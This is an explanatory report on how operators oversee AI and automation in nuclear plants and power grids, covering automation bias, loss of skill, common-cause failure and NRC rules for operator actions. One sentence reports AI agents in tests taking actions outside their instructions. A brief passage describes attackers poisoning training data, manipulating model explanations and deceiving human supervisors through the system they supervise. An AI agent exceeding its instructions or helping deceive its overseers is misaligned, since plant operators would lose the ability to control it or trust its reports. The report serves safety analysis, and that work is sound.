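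Automatic protection also failed to stop the Iberian collapse, although it worked as designed. When frequency falls, automatic load shedding disconnects customers so that demand matches the remaining generation. But the collapse started with high voltage, and disconnecting customers can make that worse because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The panel recommends switching the coils automatically and redesigning the emergency schemes to handle fast changes in voltage.

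### Failures that AI adds

An AI system can have a bad sensor or a silent software fault, like any other automation. Machine learning adds failures that give operators even less warning.

**Inputs unlike the training data.** Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training. If its errors on that data are similar to its errors on the training data, they have some reason to trust its predictions. But both datasets normally come from the same historical records, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will perform in conditions missing from those records. The Iberian collapse was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of it, but could still have produced a recommendation that looked ordinary.

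A study by the Southwest Research Institute for the NRC, which Nuclear Engineering International describes, calls for fail-safe designs that detect inputs very different from the development data. One simple method is to calculate

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $x$ is the current set of measurements, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary together. A large $D$ warns that the combination is unusual even if each measurement is in its normal range. High reactor power with a low steam flow might be one such combination. The check measures only unfamiliarity, so it can raise an alarm over a harmless situation and miss a familiar one that the model gets wrong.

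**Confident wrong outputs.** A language model's fluency tells the operator nothing about whether its diagnosis is true. Bye contrasts AI that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where he puts acceptable failure rates at around one in a million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but suppose both apply to each decision. If a person checks every answer and misses a fraction $m$ of the errors, the combined system meets the target only if

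$$0.06\,m \le 10^{-6}$$

The reviewer could then miss no more than about one error in 60,000. No plausible reviewer is that good, so a language model this accurate would need other safeguards before a safety case could rely on its answers.

**Changed behaviour after an update.** Operators learn from experience when to trust a tool. If the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions, that experience may no longer apply, and the screen may look the same as before. The model may get worse at handling a rare fault even if its average accuracy improves.

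Something similar happened with the 737 MAX, without any machine learning. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at lower speeds but did not update some of the certification documents, according to the review cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s could also have expected a sensor-disagreement message that the new aircraft did not show. An AI update in a control room would need the same tests as a new system, at least for the functions it could affect, and operators would need to know about it.

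**Falsified measurements.** An attacker who can change sensor data may be able to mislead both the AI and the person supervising it without attacking the AI model itself. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, replayed recorded normal readings while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

AI gives attackers more options. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can corrupt the training data, make tiny changes to the inputs, or manipulate the explanations meant to help people understand the model. They can also target human oversight itself, because supervisors depend on information from the system they supervise. If an attack is slow, an operator may have hours to respond but no reason to suspect it.

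**One model at many sites.** Engineers often use several pieces of equipment so that one can fail safely. If two units each fail with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures affects both at once, the chance of losing both is roughly

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If two systems each fail with probability $p = 0.01$ and their failures are fully independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If one failure in ten is shared, that chance rises to about 1 in 900. Two copies of the same AI model would probably make the same mistake on the same unfamiliar input, so the second copy would add almost no protection.

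The same problem applies across a fleet of reactors or thousands of batteries. An operator who sees a fault at one site cannot tell that every other site has it too. A simple version of this has already happened on the Iberian grid, where many wind and solar plants followed the same fixed rule and reduced their reactive power absorption together. If many batteries ran on one model, a single bad update could make them all charge or discharge at the wrong moment, before system operators could telephone their owners.

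In tests, AI agents have also taken actions outside their instructions. A supervisor can reliably detect these actions only through records the agent cannot alter.

### Which of these failures can a watching person stop?

The table sorts the failures by the least protection that could plausibly stop them.

| What it takes | Failures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A watching person | Wrong advice from an AI assistant; changed behaviour after an announced update | The person has time to check and another source of information |
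| An independent instrument | A lamp that shows only the command; stalled alarm software; a bad sensor feeding a controller; inputs unlike the training data; falsified measurements | The instrument does not depend on the faulty signal or software |
| Automatic protection | A fast voltage collapse; a dangerous command from acting AI that takes effect within seconds; the same error at many sites at once | Its designers planned for this kind of failure |

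Some of these failures could move to another row if the circumstances changed. Catching wrong advice during a fast disturbance takes more than a person watching. The Iberian voltage problem might not yet have needed automatic protection at 10:30 in the morning. The 737 MAX needed an independent instrument first. Comparing its two angle sensors would have revealed that they disagreed, though not which one was wrong. That would have been enough for MCAS, because the aircraft could fly without it and the software could have switched it off. A reactor's water-level controller has to keep working, so engineers would usually want a third sensor to help identify the wrong reading.

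Moving a task from people to automatic equipment introduces new risks. If Spain's grid operator automates its shunt reactors, they can respond within the seconds available, but a false voltage reading could switch them at the wrong time. They would therefore need independent measurements, as MCAS did.

The person can catch even the failures in the first row only if they actually check. An operator who has seen an AI assistant give good advice for months may stop looking at the other source of information, and experiments on human monitoring suggest that this is a serious risk.

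## How reliably do people catch these failures?

People regularly accept wrong advice from machines, and they often struggle to take over when automation fails. Experiments don't give a single detection rate for control rooms, because results vary greatly with the task and with people's habits of checking. Most of the numbers come from clinicians, pilots and students. Few experiments have used licensed nuclear operators, and their results are less consistent.

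### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant leaves its operators with the hardest work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and operators get the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the plant is behaving abnormally, but operators have had less practice because the automatic controller has been doing the routine work.

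An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions and have the output settle smoothly, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over without warning lacks this understanding, and so takes longer to diagnose the problem when time is short.

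If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the operator monitoring it can't check its decisions step by step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, which masks the fault until the controller can no longer compensate.

Bainbridge supported this mostly with reasoning and examples from industry. At one automated plant she knew of, operators on the night shift would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. Later experiments have tested parts of her argument and suggest that monitoring fails in several distinct ways.

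### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, or an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. In the main part of the test, its suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

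*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects similar results from other fields. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added to the biased AI, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

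These figures give a rough break-even point. If a fraction $q$ of the advice is like the accurate AI's and the rest is like the biased AI's, the advice improves average accuracy only if

$$4.4\,q > 11.3\,(1-q)$$

This requires $q$ to be above 0.72, or above 0.80 if the benefit is the smaller 2.9 points. Many AI tools would exceed these thresholds. But an assistant can raise average accuracy while making its users less accurate on the cases it gets wrong, and in a control room those few cases may matter more than the average.

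Asking operators whether they would check a machine's advice is a poor substitute for testing them. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automatic alert, but did when they received one in a simulator.

### Loss of situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. An operator can lose it without accepting any wrong advice, because the automation makes it unnecessary to follow the details.

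In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known evidence on how reliably people catch these failures, an earlier meta-analysis by most of the same researchers. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or took on later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

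The researchers measured how consistently each result rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation (0.51) but worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task themselves (−0.34). Their situation awareness also declined (−0.29), although this result was only just statistically significant. The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

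The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. An AI tool makes this change when it goes from diagnosing a leak to recommending that the operator close a particular valve. The tool is only advising in both cases, so leaving the final action to the operator may not be enough to preserve their awareness.

Tao (2021) found a similar pattern with emergency procedures for nuclear plants. Operators who used highly automated procedures performed well with a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell.

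### Declining vigilance

Even a person who distrusts the automation may stop noticing things after watching it for long enough. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six of these in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

Bainbridge drew on this research when she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Her claim goes further than Mackworth's results, in which subjects still caught most of the jumps. But those jumps came every few minutes on average, and a control-room operator may wait years for a particular failure.

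Operators can rely on alarms instead of watching for failures themselves, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to have them copy readings into a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can do this without taking in the values.

### Loss of skill

The most direct recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

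It is hard to be sure that the AI caused this drop. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity that would settle it, which they call the skilling effect:

$$\lambda_t = \bar{Y}_t(\text{AI until } t\text{, then none}) - \bar{Y}_t(\text{never any AI})$$

Each $\bar{Y}_t$ is the average outcome at time $t$. If higher values are better, a negative $\lambda_t$ means that people who lose the AI do worse than people who never had it. The colonoscopy study compared the same clinics at two different times, with no group that never had the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

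Nuclear operators have some protection because they practise regularly on simulators. That protection will weaken if the AI is switched on in every session.

### Evidence from control rooms

Researchers at the Halden project tested whether operators notice errors in computerised procedures. The software uses plant measurements to check each step, and shows a green tick if the plant meets the condition for that step and a red cross if it doesn't. At a training centre, operators without licences noticed the false crosses but not the false ticks. This makes sense, because a false cross holds up the work and prompts someone to investigate, while a false tick doesn't.

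In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew did check everything, as their plant's rules of conduct required and as they had practised. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for human oversight, because it suggests that training and working rules can overcome automation bias. But checking everything takes effort, and a crew may not be able to keep it up during a busy emergency.

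Researchers also dispute whether the lumberjack effect occurs in real control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning gave expert operators realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the effect. Wickens and colleagues agree that the degree of automation made no difference in that experiment but deny that the experiment was a proper test.

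Jamieson and Skraaning have broader doubts about predicting performance in complex work because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. One null result is weak evidence that the lumberjack effect is absent from nuclear plants, but it is a good reason not to apply the average from 18 mixed experiments to a reactor crew.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on 47 graduate students in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, including a failed pressure controller and a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. Everyone had on-screen procedures. About half also had an AI system that identified the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before an alarm, and suggested an exact control setting.

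The students with AI reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were about the same in both groups. According to the abstract, AI increased situation awareness, but in the detailed results the AI group had lower awareness scores. Eye tracking showed that this group focused more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures.

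Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so a student who followed every one of them would have done well. The experiment is good evidence that AI advice can speed up a response, but it does not show whether the students would have caught a wrong suggestion.

For power grids, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with one participant, who worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid, with and without a neural network called ACAT. The tool recommends ways to prevent the overloads or voltage problems that would follow the loss of a line or transformer.

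The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, but its effect on completion times was not statistically significant. ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. ACAT also identified equipment by number, while operators are used to substation names. The participant trusted ACAT less than the written procedures in five of the seven scenarios.

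The participant rejected bad advice here, but their trust also stayed low in two scenarios where the solution reached with ACAT needed smaller changes to the grid. In another scenario, they made a mistake by departing from a computer-checked plan. They found a complete solution in the study software but left out a step on the simulated live grid, confident that a single action would be enough, and some equipment remained outside its limits.

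### When people and AI do better together

Machine advice often improves human decisions. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which a decision aid helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The aid reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. In a trial that Stein cites, GPT-4 raised clinicians' accuracy in a chest-pain scenario from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

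Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This is a problem for human oversight, because companies have the most reason to install AI where it outperforms their staff. But average accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor. A person who makes routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they stop a rare error that would damage the plant. Experiments with a few dozen ordinary cases can't measure well how often people stop such errors.

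### How far the results apply to licensed crews

A nuclear crew has more chances to notice a wrong recommendation than a radiologist in an experiment, who usually judges each image alone, because the crew works as a team with written procedures and many separate instruments. But Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

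Students are a reasonable substitute for licensed operators for some purposes. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the NRC's human performance test facility, reports that they can help identify workload problems. But the difference between the two Halden groups suggests that students may not detect faults as licensed operators do, since much of the crew's protection came from its way of working.

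Laboratory results may also overestimate how reliably real crews catch errors. The mammography suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, so mammogram readers had repeated chances to learn to be careful. An operator whose assistant is wrong once a year gets few such chances. Most experiments are too short to show how habits change. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

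### What helps people catch errors

One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the AI's recommendation and explanation, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. This is fairly good evidence, though the task involved no danger or expertise. The extra step also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. The method therefore suits a slow diagnosis much better than a fast disturbance.

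Displaying the AI's uncertainty has weaker support. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. In a control room, the score would also have to be low when the AI was wrong, which is hardest to ensure in unfamiliar conditions.

Showing operators what the automation is doing may be more useful. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports benefits from this in a full-scope nuclear simulator. A display might show which valve a controller is moving and for what purpose. Operators can check that against the plant's instruments more easily than they can check an AI's explanation of its own diagnosis. This may be why transparency helped in the simulator while explanations did little for the clinicians in Stein's review.

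To prevent loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The evidence for this is mainly the general finding that unused skills fade, because few experiments have compared practice schedules. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from training in which the automation is made to fail than from warnings that it could, though some automation bias remains. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if employers planted failures in it, so a simulator is the right place for this training.

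Giving the person an active part in the task can also help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with pilots on a simulated flight task. They responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but left weapon release to them than when it did everything.

People who oversee an AI also need checking tasks that are worth doing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These are participants' opinions, and nobody measured whether the preferred methods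 caught more errors.

### Responsibility when the choices are restricted

Stein also reports that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they felt personally accountable for the result, but that merely requiring them to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. This is a problem for interfaces that protect operators from mistakes by removing options.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested such an interface with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the six actions available. The person then had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. The AI system always kept the correct action, except on the last flight, where every action led to a crash.

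People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than people in the other groups, and felt that they had less influence over it and knew less about the situation. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two options and people with six. But only the single-option group chose more accurately, so restricting the options improved safety only when it left no real choice. People in that group could reject the option they were given, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

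The participants were not trained supervisors, and people who feel less responsible may still notice errors just as often. The experiment also did not test an AI system that removed the right action and left a wrong one. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that a single "approve" button keeps a person meaningfully in charge. Bainbridge made a related objection in 1983, arguing that if an operator only passes on the computer's instructions, a more reliable device could do the same job.

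## When may a safety case count on an operator's action?

A nuclear safety case may count on an operator's action only if the plant's owner can show that the operator will have enough time, information and working equipment to carry it out. A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a plant is safe enough to run. Engineers call an operator's action a credited human action if the safety case relies on it to prevent or limit an accident. To credit an action, they specify its steps and a time in minutes, which a regulator can check, rather than just giving an assurance that someone will step in.

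Some American plants have relied on operators without making that case. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety equipment along with those of its backups. The NRC then required plants to keep a single fire from damaging both sets of cables, for instance with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, a common barrier material called Thermo-Lag turned out to fail sooner than it should. Some plants planned to compensate by sending operators out to work valves and breakers by hand, but didn't ask the NRC to approve the plans. The NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rules. The industry replied that it had thought past practice and NRC guidance allowed it.

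A safety case can count on an operator's action only if the action is both feasible and reliable. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives the criteria for judging this. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if the crew succeeds only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions.

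### Identifying the action and the time available

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) covers the design of control rooms and the work people do in them. It has applicants use two analyses to identify important operator actions. In the accident analysis, engineers work through a set of events, such as a broken pipe, and note every operator action that a safe outcome depends on. In the probabilistic risk assessment, they estimate how likely different combinations of failures are to find the human errors that would add most to the risk. An action credited in the accident analysis counts as important even if the risk assessment gives it little weight.

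Applicants must also analyse how operators monitor automatic systems, notice when they fail and take over. The existing method would therefore cover a duty to supervise an AI controller.

The time available runs from the cue for an action, such as an alarm, to the harm that follows if nobody acts. Engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. Suppose a reactor has shut down but lost the pumps that feed its steam generators, as at Three Mile Island. The fuel still gives off heat, which boils away the remaining water in roughly

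$$t = \frac{mL}{P}$$

where $m$ is the mass of water, $L$ is the energy needed to boil each kilogram, and $P$ is the heating power. With 60,000 kilograms of water, 1.5 megajoules per kilogram and 50 megawatts of heat, the water lasts 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes. If the low-level alarm sounds after five minutes, the operators have 25 minutes left. For a real plant, engineers use detailed computer models, partly because the heat falls over time.

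Because the clock starts at the cue, a safety case can count on the operator's action only if the cue appears. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to act in 2003 but no alarms to alert them. In the steam generator example, an AI alarm filter that held back the low-level alarm for ten minutes would use up ten of the 25 minutes available.

### Measuring the time required

Engineers next list the operators' steps in order. These include mental work, such as diagnosing the fault and choosing a procedure, as well as moving switches. Early in a design, engineers can estimate the time for each step from interviews, mock-ups or software models of human behaviour. Later, a crew performs the whole sequence on a simulator. If the action needs more people than the normal shift provides, the time to call them in counts too.

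The NRC's fire criteria cover actions outside the control room. A simulator is of limited use for these, so a crew has to walk through the action in the plant. The plant should not pick its most recently trained crew or let the crew prepare. Anyone who might have to come from elsewhere should start as far away as is reasonable, and people who would need breathing apparatus in a real fire should wear it.

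In one example the NRC used to work out a safety margin, a fire threatens one of two cooling systems, and two operators have to secure the other.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Staff detect and locate the fire | 5 |
| Two operators reach the control room and get instructions | 3 |
| They go to the equipment and check in by radio | 4 |
| The control room starts the safe cooling system and stops the threatened one | 1 |
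| One operator cuts the power to three valves so that they stay in position | 3 |
| The other closes a valve by hand | 4 |
| The first operator disconnects the threatened system's pump | 3 |
| The control room confirms that everything is in place | 1 |
| Total | 24 |

A panel of six experts estimated in 2004 how much longer this would take in a real fire, with water on the floor, trouble with the radios and a less capable crew. Their totals ranged from about 1.25 to 2 times the original, with an average of about 1.5. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves that the operators needed open, and the panel stretched a 32-minute demonstration to between 43 and 60 minutes. It settled on a margin of at least two, which also left some time for operators to notice and correct their own mistakes:

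$$t_{\text{available}} \ge 2\,t_{\text{demonstrated}}$$

If a crew took 13 minutes to restore water to the steam generators in the earlier example, this test would require 26 minutes to be available. The action would fail because only 25 minutes are available, even though the crew would finish with 12 minutes to spare.

A panel of six people based the factor of two on their judgement rather than recorded times from real fires, and meant it only for fire actions outside the control room. The NRC lets plants justify a margin in other ways. For important actions in general, its review model requires a margin and a reason for it, but doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

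### Checking that the cues and controls survive

A safety case may count only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work in the accident under study, so it can't count on an alarm that would lose power. In a fire, damaged wiring can drive a motorised valve so hard against its seat that nobody can turn it by hand afterwards. A plant that counts on someone opening that valve by hand has to show that this won't happen.

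An operator who has to open a valve during a fire can't also be fighting the fire. The NRC also does not allow a plant to count on an operator's action if smoke could seriously affect visibility.

The lamp at Three Mile Island worked throughout the accident, but it showed only the command to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Checking that the lamp had power would not have revealed this problem. If a credited action depends on an AI diagnosis, the computers, network links and sensors behind it have to be checked to make sure they would survive the accident, and the diagnosis has to be checked to make sure it would be right in those conditions.

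### Which guidance is current

The two NRC documents are still in use, but an applicant may propose another method because binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The human factors chapter of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, last revised in 2016, still refers applicants to the 2012 review model. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) also refers applicants to that model, but notes that it was made for large water-cooled reactors and lets reviewers adapt it to new designs, some of which may have no credited human actions. The NRC still posts the 2007 fire criteria as a reference for its staff.

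Engineers also use the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. It provides methods for calculating, validating and tracking time limits on manual actions. An earlier edition, which GlobalSpec summarises, set minimum times that a plant's design had to allow before its owner could count on an operator's action. Engineers used these minimums to decide whether a person could do the job or the plant needed automatic equipment, not to predict how quickly operators would act.

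### Human reliability analysis

Passing a time test doesn't tell engineers how often an operator will fail. Human reliability analysis tries to answer that. It identifies the errors people could make in a task, estimates how likely each one is, and feeds the results into the probabilistic risk assessment. The basic quantity is the human error probability:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{number of opportunities for error}}$$

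If crews choose the wrong procedure in 3 of 300 simulator sessions, the estimated probability of that error is 0.01. Serious accidents are too rare for analysts to count errors this way, so they combine simulator results with expert judgement and adjust for conditions such as stress, training and display quality.

Some methods work from response times. One of them, which Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes, calculates the probability that a crew does not respond in time:

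$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left[\frac{\ln(T/T_{1/2})}{\sigma}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the time available for deciding what to do, excluding the time needed to do it. $T_{1/2}$ is the median time that crews take to decide, $\sigma$ measures how much their decision times vary, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution. In the steam generator example, if the work takes five of the 25 minutes, the median crew needs eight minutes to decide, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $T$ is 20 minutes and about 3% of crews would respond too late. If a confusing display raised the median to 12 minutes, about 15% would. The median crew would still finish with eight minutes to spare, so a single successful demonstration could easily fail to reveal the problem.

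This formula covers only slow responses. A crew that follows a wrong AI diagnosis may respond very quickly, so analysts would have to estimate that error separately.

### Manual action as a backup for digital protection

A reactor's protection system has redundant channels, so one broken part can't prevent a shutdown. But if every channel runs the same software, one design error can disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. One bad AI model could similarly fail at many sites.

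Testing can rule out such errors only if the device is very simple. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, as well as every path through the logic. Ten sensors that can each report 4,096 values have about $10^{36}$ possible combinations, not counting the sequences in which those combinations could occur.

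For the most important digital systems, the NRC has applicants consider what would happen if the software failed in every channel. Under a 2023 policy, they must show that they have reasonably prevented the failure or limited its effects, or that it adds little risk. One way to do this is to provide a backup, either an automatic system or an operator, that is unlikely to fail from the same cause.

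The NRC accepts an operator's action as the backup to a digital system if a human factors evaluation shows that the action is feasible and reliable. The operator's displays and controls also have to be within reach, work under the conditions of the accident, and differ enough from the digital system not to share its fault. A manual switch should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that the operator's command doesn't have to pass through the software it is meant to replace.

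The time test can be easier to pass in an analysis of these software failures than in an ordinary accident analysis. Because the NRC considers the failures unlikely, it lets applicants assume realistic starting conditions instead of pessimistic ones. That will often lengthen the calculated time available, so an action that is too slow for the ordinary analysis may be acceptable in this one.

An AI adviser could undermine this kind of backup even if the switch still works. Suppose the operators rely solely on an AI tool to alert them to the failure, and the tool gets its data from the failed digital system. The operators would not know that they needed to use the switch.

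### When the operator is checking an AI

Independence matters just as much if the operator's task is to catch an AI system's mistakes. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 demands, and the operator misses a dangerous output with probability $p = 0.01$. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability

$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or once in 100,000 demands. But whatever misled the AI may also mislead the operator. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC gives the standard account of THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an older method that has formulas for this. They give the probability that a second task fails once the first has failed, for different degrees of dependence between the two.

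| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the operator misses the AI's error | Joint failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p$ | 1% | 1 |
| Low | $(1+19p)/20$ | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | $(1+6p)/7$ | 15% | 15 |
| High | $(1+p)/2$ | 50.5% | 50 |

THERP covers linked human tasks, such as one person reading a gauge and another checking the reading. Nobody has established that its formulas hold for a person checking an AI, so these numbers are only illustrative.

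They do show how much an assumption of independence can hide. The formula for low dependence is the same as

$$\frac{1}{20}\times 1 + \frac{19}{20}\times p$$

Under low dependence, the operator is certain to miss the error in one case out of 20 and has the usual 1% chance, $p$, of missing it in the other 19. Better training can reduce $p$, but it can't remove that one case in 20. If training halved $p$, joint failures would fall by half under independence, but only from about 6.0 to 5.5 per 100,000 under low dependence. Beyond a certain point, making the operator's errors less dependent on the AI's is more useful than making the operator more skilful.

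Shared sensors are the most obvious source of dependence, because a false reading can mislead both the AI and the operator. A shared display can also create dependence if the AI selects the readings it shows, because a reading that contradicts the AI's diagnosis may be missing. The operator's trust in the AI's output is harder to remove by design. The least experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were wrong about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, which is worse than the figure for high dependence in the table.

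A plant could reduce dependence by giving operators a separate instrument with its own display, or by having one crew member work from the written procedure without seeing the AI's advice. Both take time, which engineers would have to add to the time required. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators alert by randomly mixing bad advice with good. An operator in a working plant might act on the bad advice, which is another reason to plant errors only in simulators.

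### Can engineers analyse the person and the AI separately?

Bye leaves open whether engineers can analyse the AI by itself or have to treat the person and the AI as one system. Bye expects most modern methods of human reliability analysis to remain usable because they start from the person's role. Seen from that role, AI may not add new kinds of failure, because an operator has to supervise any automation and take over from it.

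That is a reasonable case for keeping the existing methods to define the operator's task and its time limit, but it is less convincing for the probability of a joint failure. Engineers could establish the figure of one in 1,000 by testing the AI alone and the 1% by testing operators alone, but they have to test the two together to find out which row of the table applies.

The most direct test is to give crews wrong AI outputs on a simulator and count how many they miss. Crews would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. A training centre could run that many trials, but as in the mammography experiment, frequent errors would probably make crews more alert and the result too optimistic.

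## What do the rules for existing reactors require, and which of them assume a human?

American law requires licensed people at the controls of every operating power reactor, however capable its automation is. Most other rules for existing reactors specify what must happen but not that a person must do it. A plant can therefore install an AI adviser under today's rules, sometimes without asking the NRC first, but replacing an operator with AI would conflict with several of those rules.

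### Who may work the controls

The NRC's binding rules are in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.54 sets conditions for reactor licences. Under paragraph (i), a plant's owner "may not permit the manipulation of the controls" by anyone without an operator's or senior operator's licence, except trainees directed in person by a licensed operator.

The regulations define "controls" narrowly, as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away), such as the mechanism that moves a control rod. Other equipment can affect power less directly, for example by sending colder water to the core. Under paragraph (j), people may operate such equipment only if a licensed operator at the controls knows and agrees.

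Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and paragraph (l) puts senior operators in charge of the other operators. Paragraph (m) sets minimum crew sizes, which the NRC introduced in 1983 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. A site with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift while the reactor is running. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls.

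Even brief absences count as breaches. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* includes a case in which a supervisor stepped out for about 40 seconds. At the Byron plant in Illinois in 1993, the control room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes while one of its two reactors was at full power. The remaining operators didn't notice until a colleague called to speak to the senior engineer.

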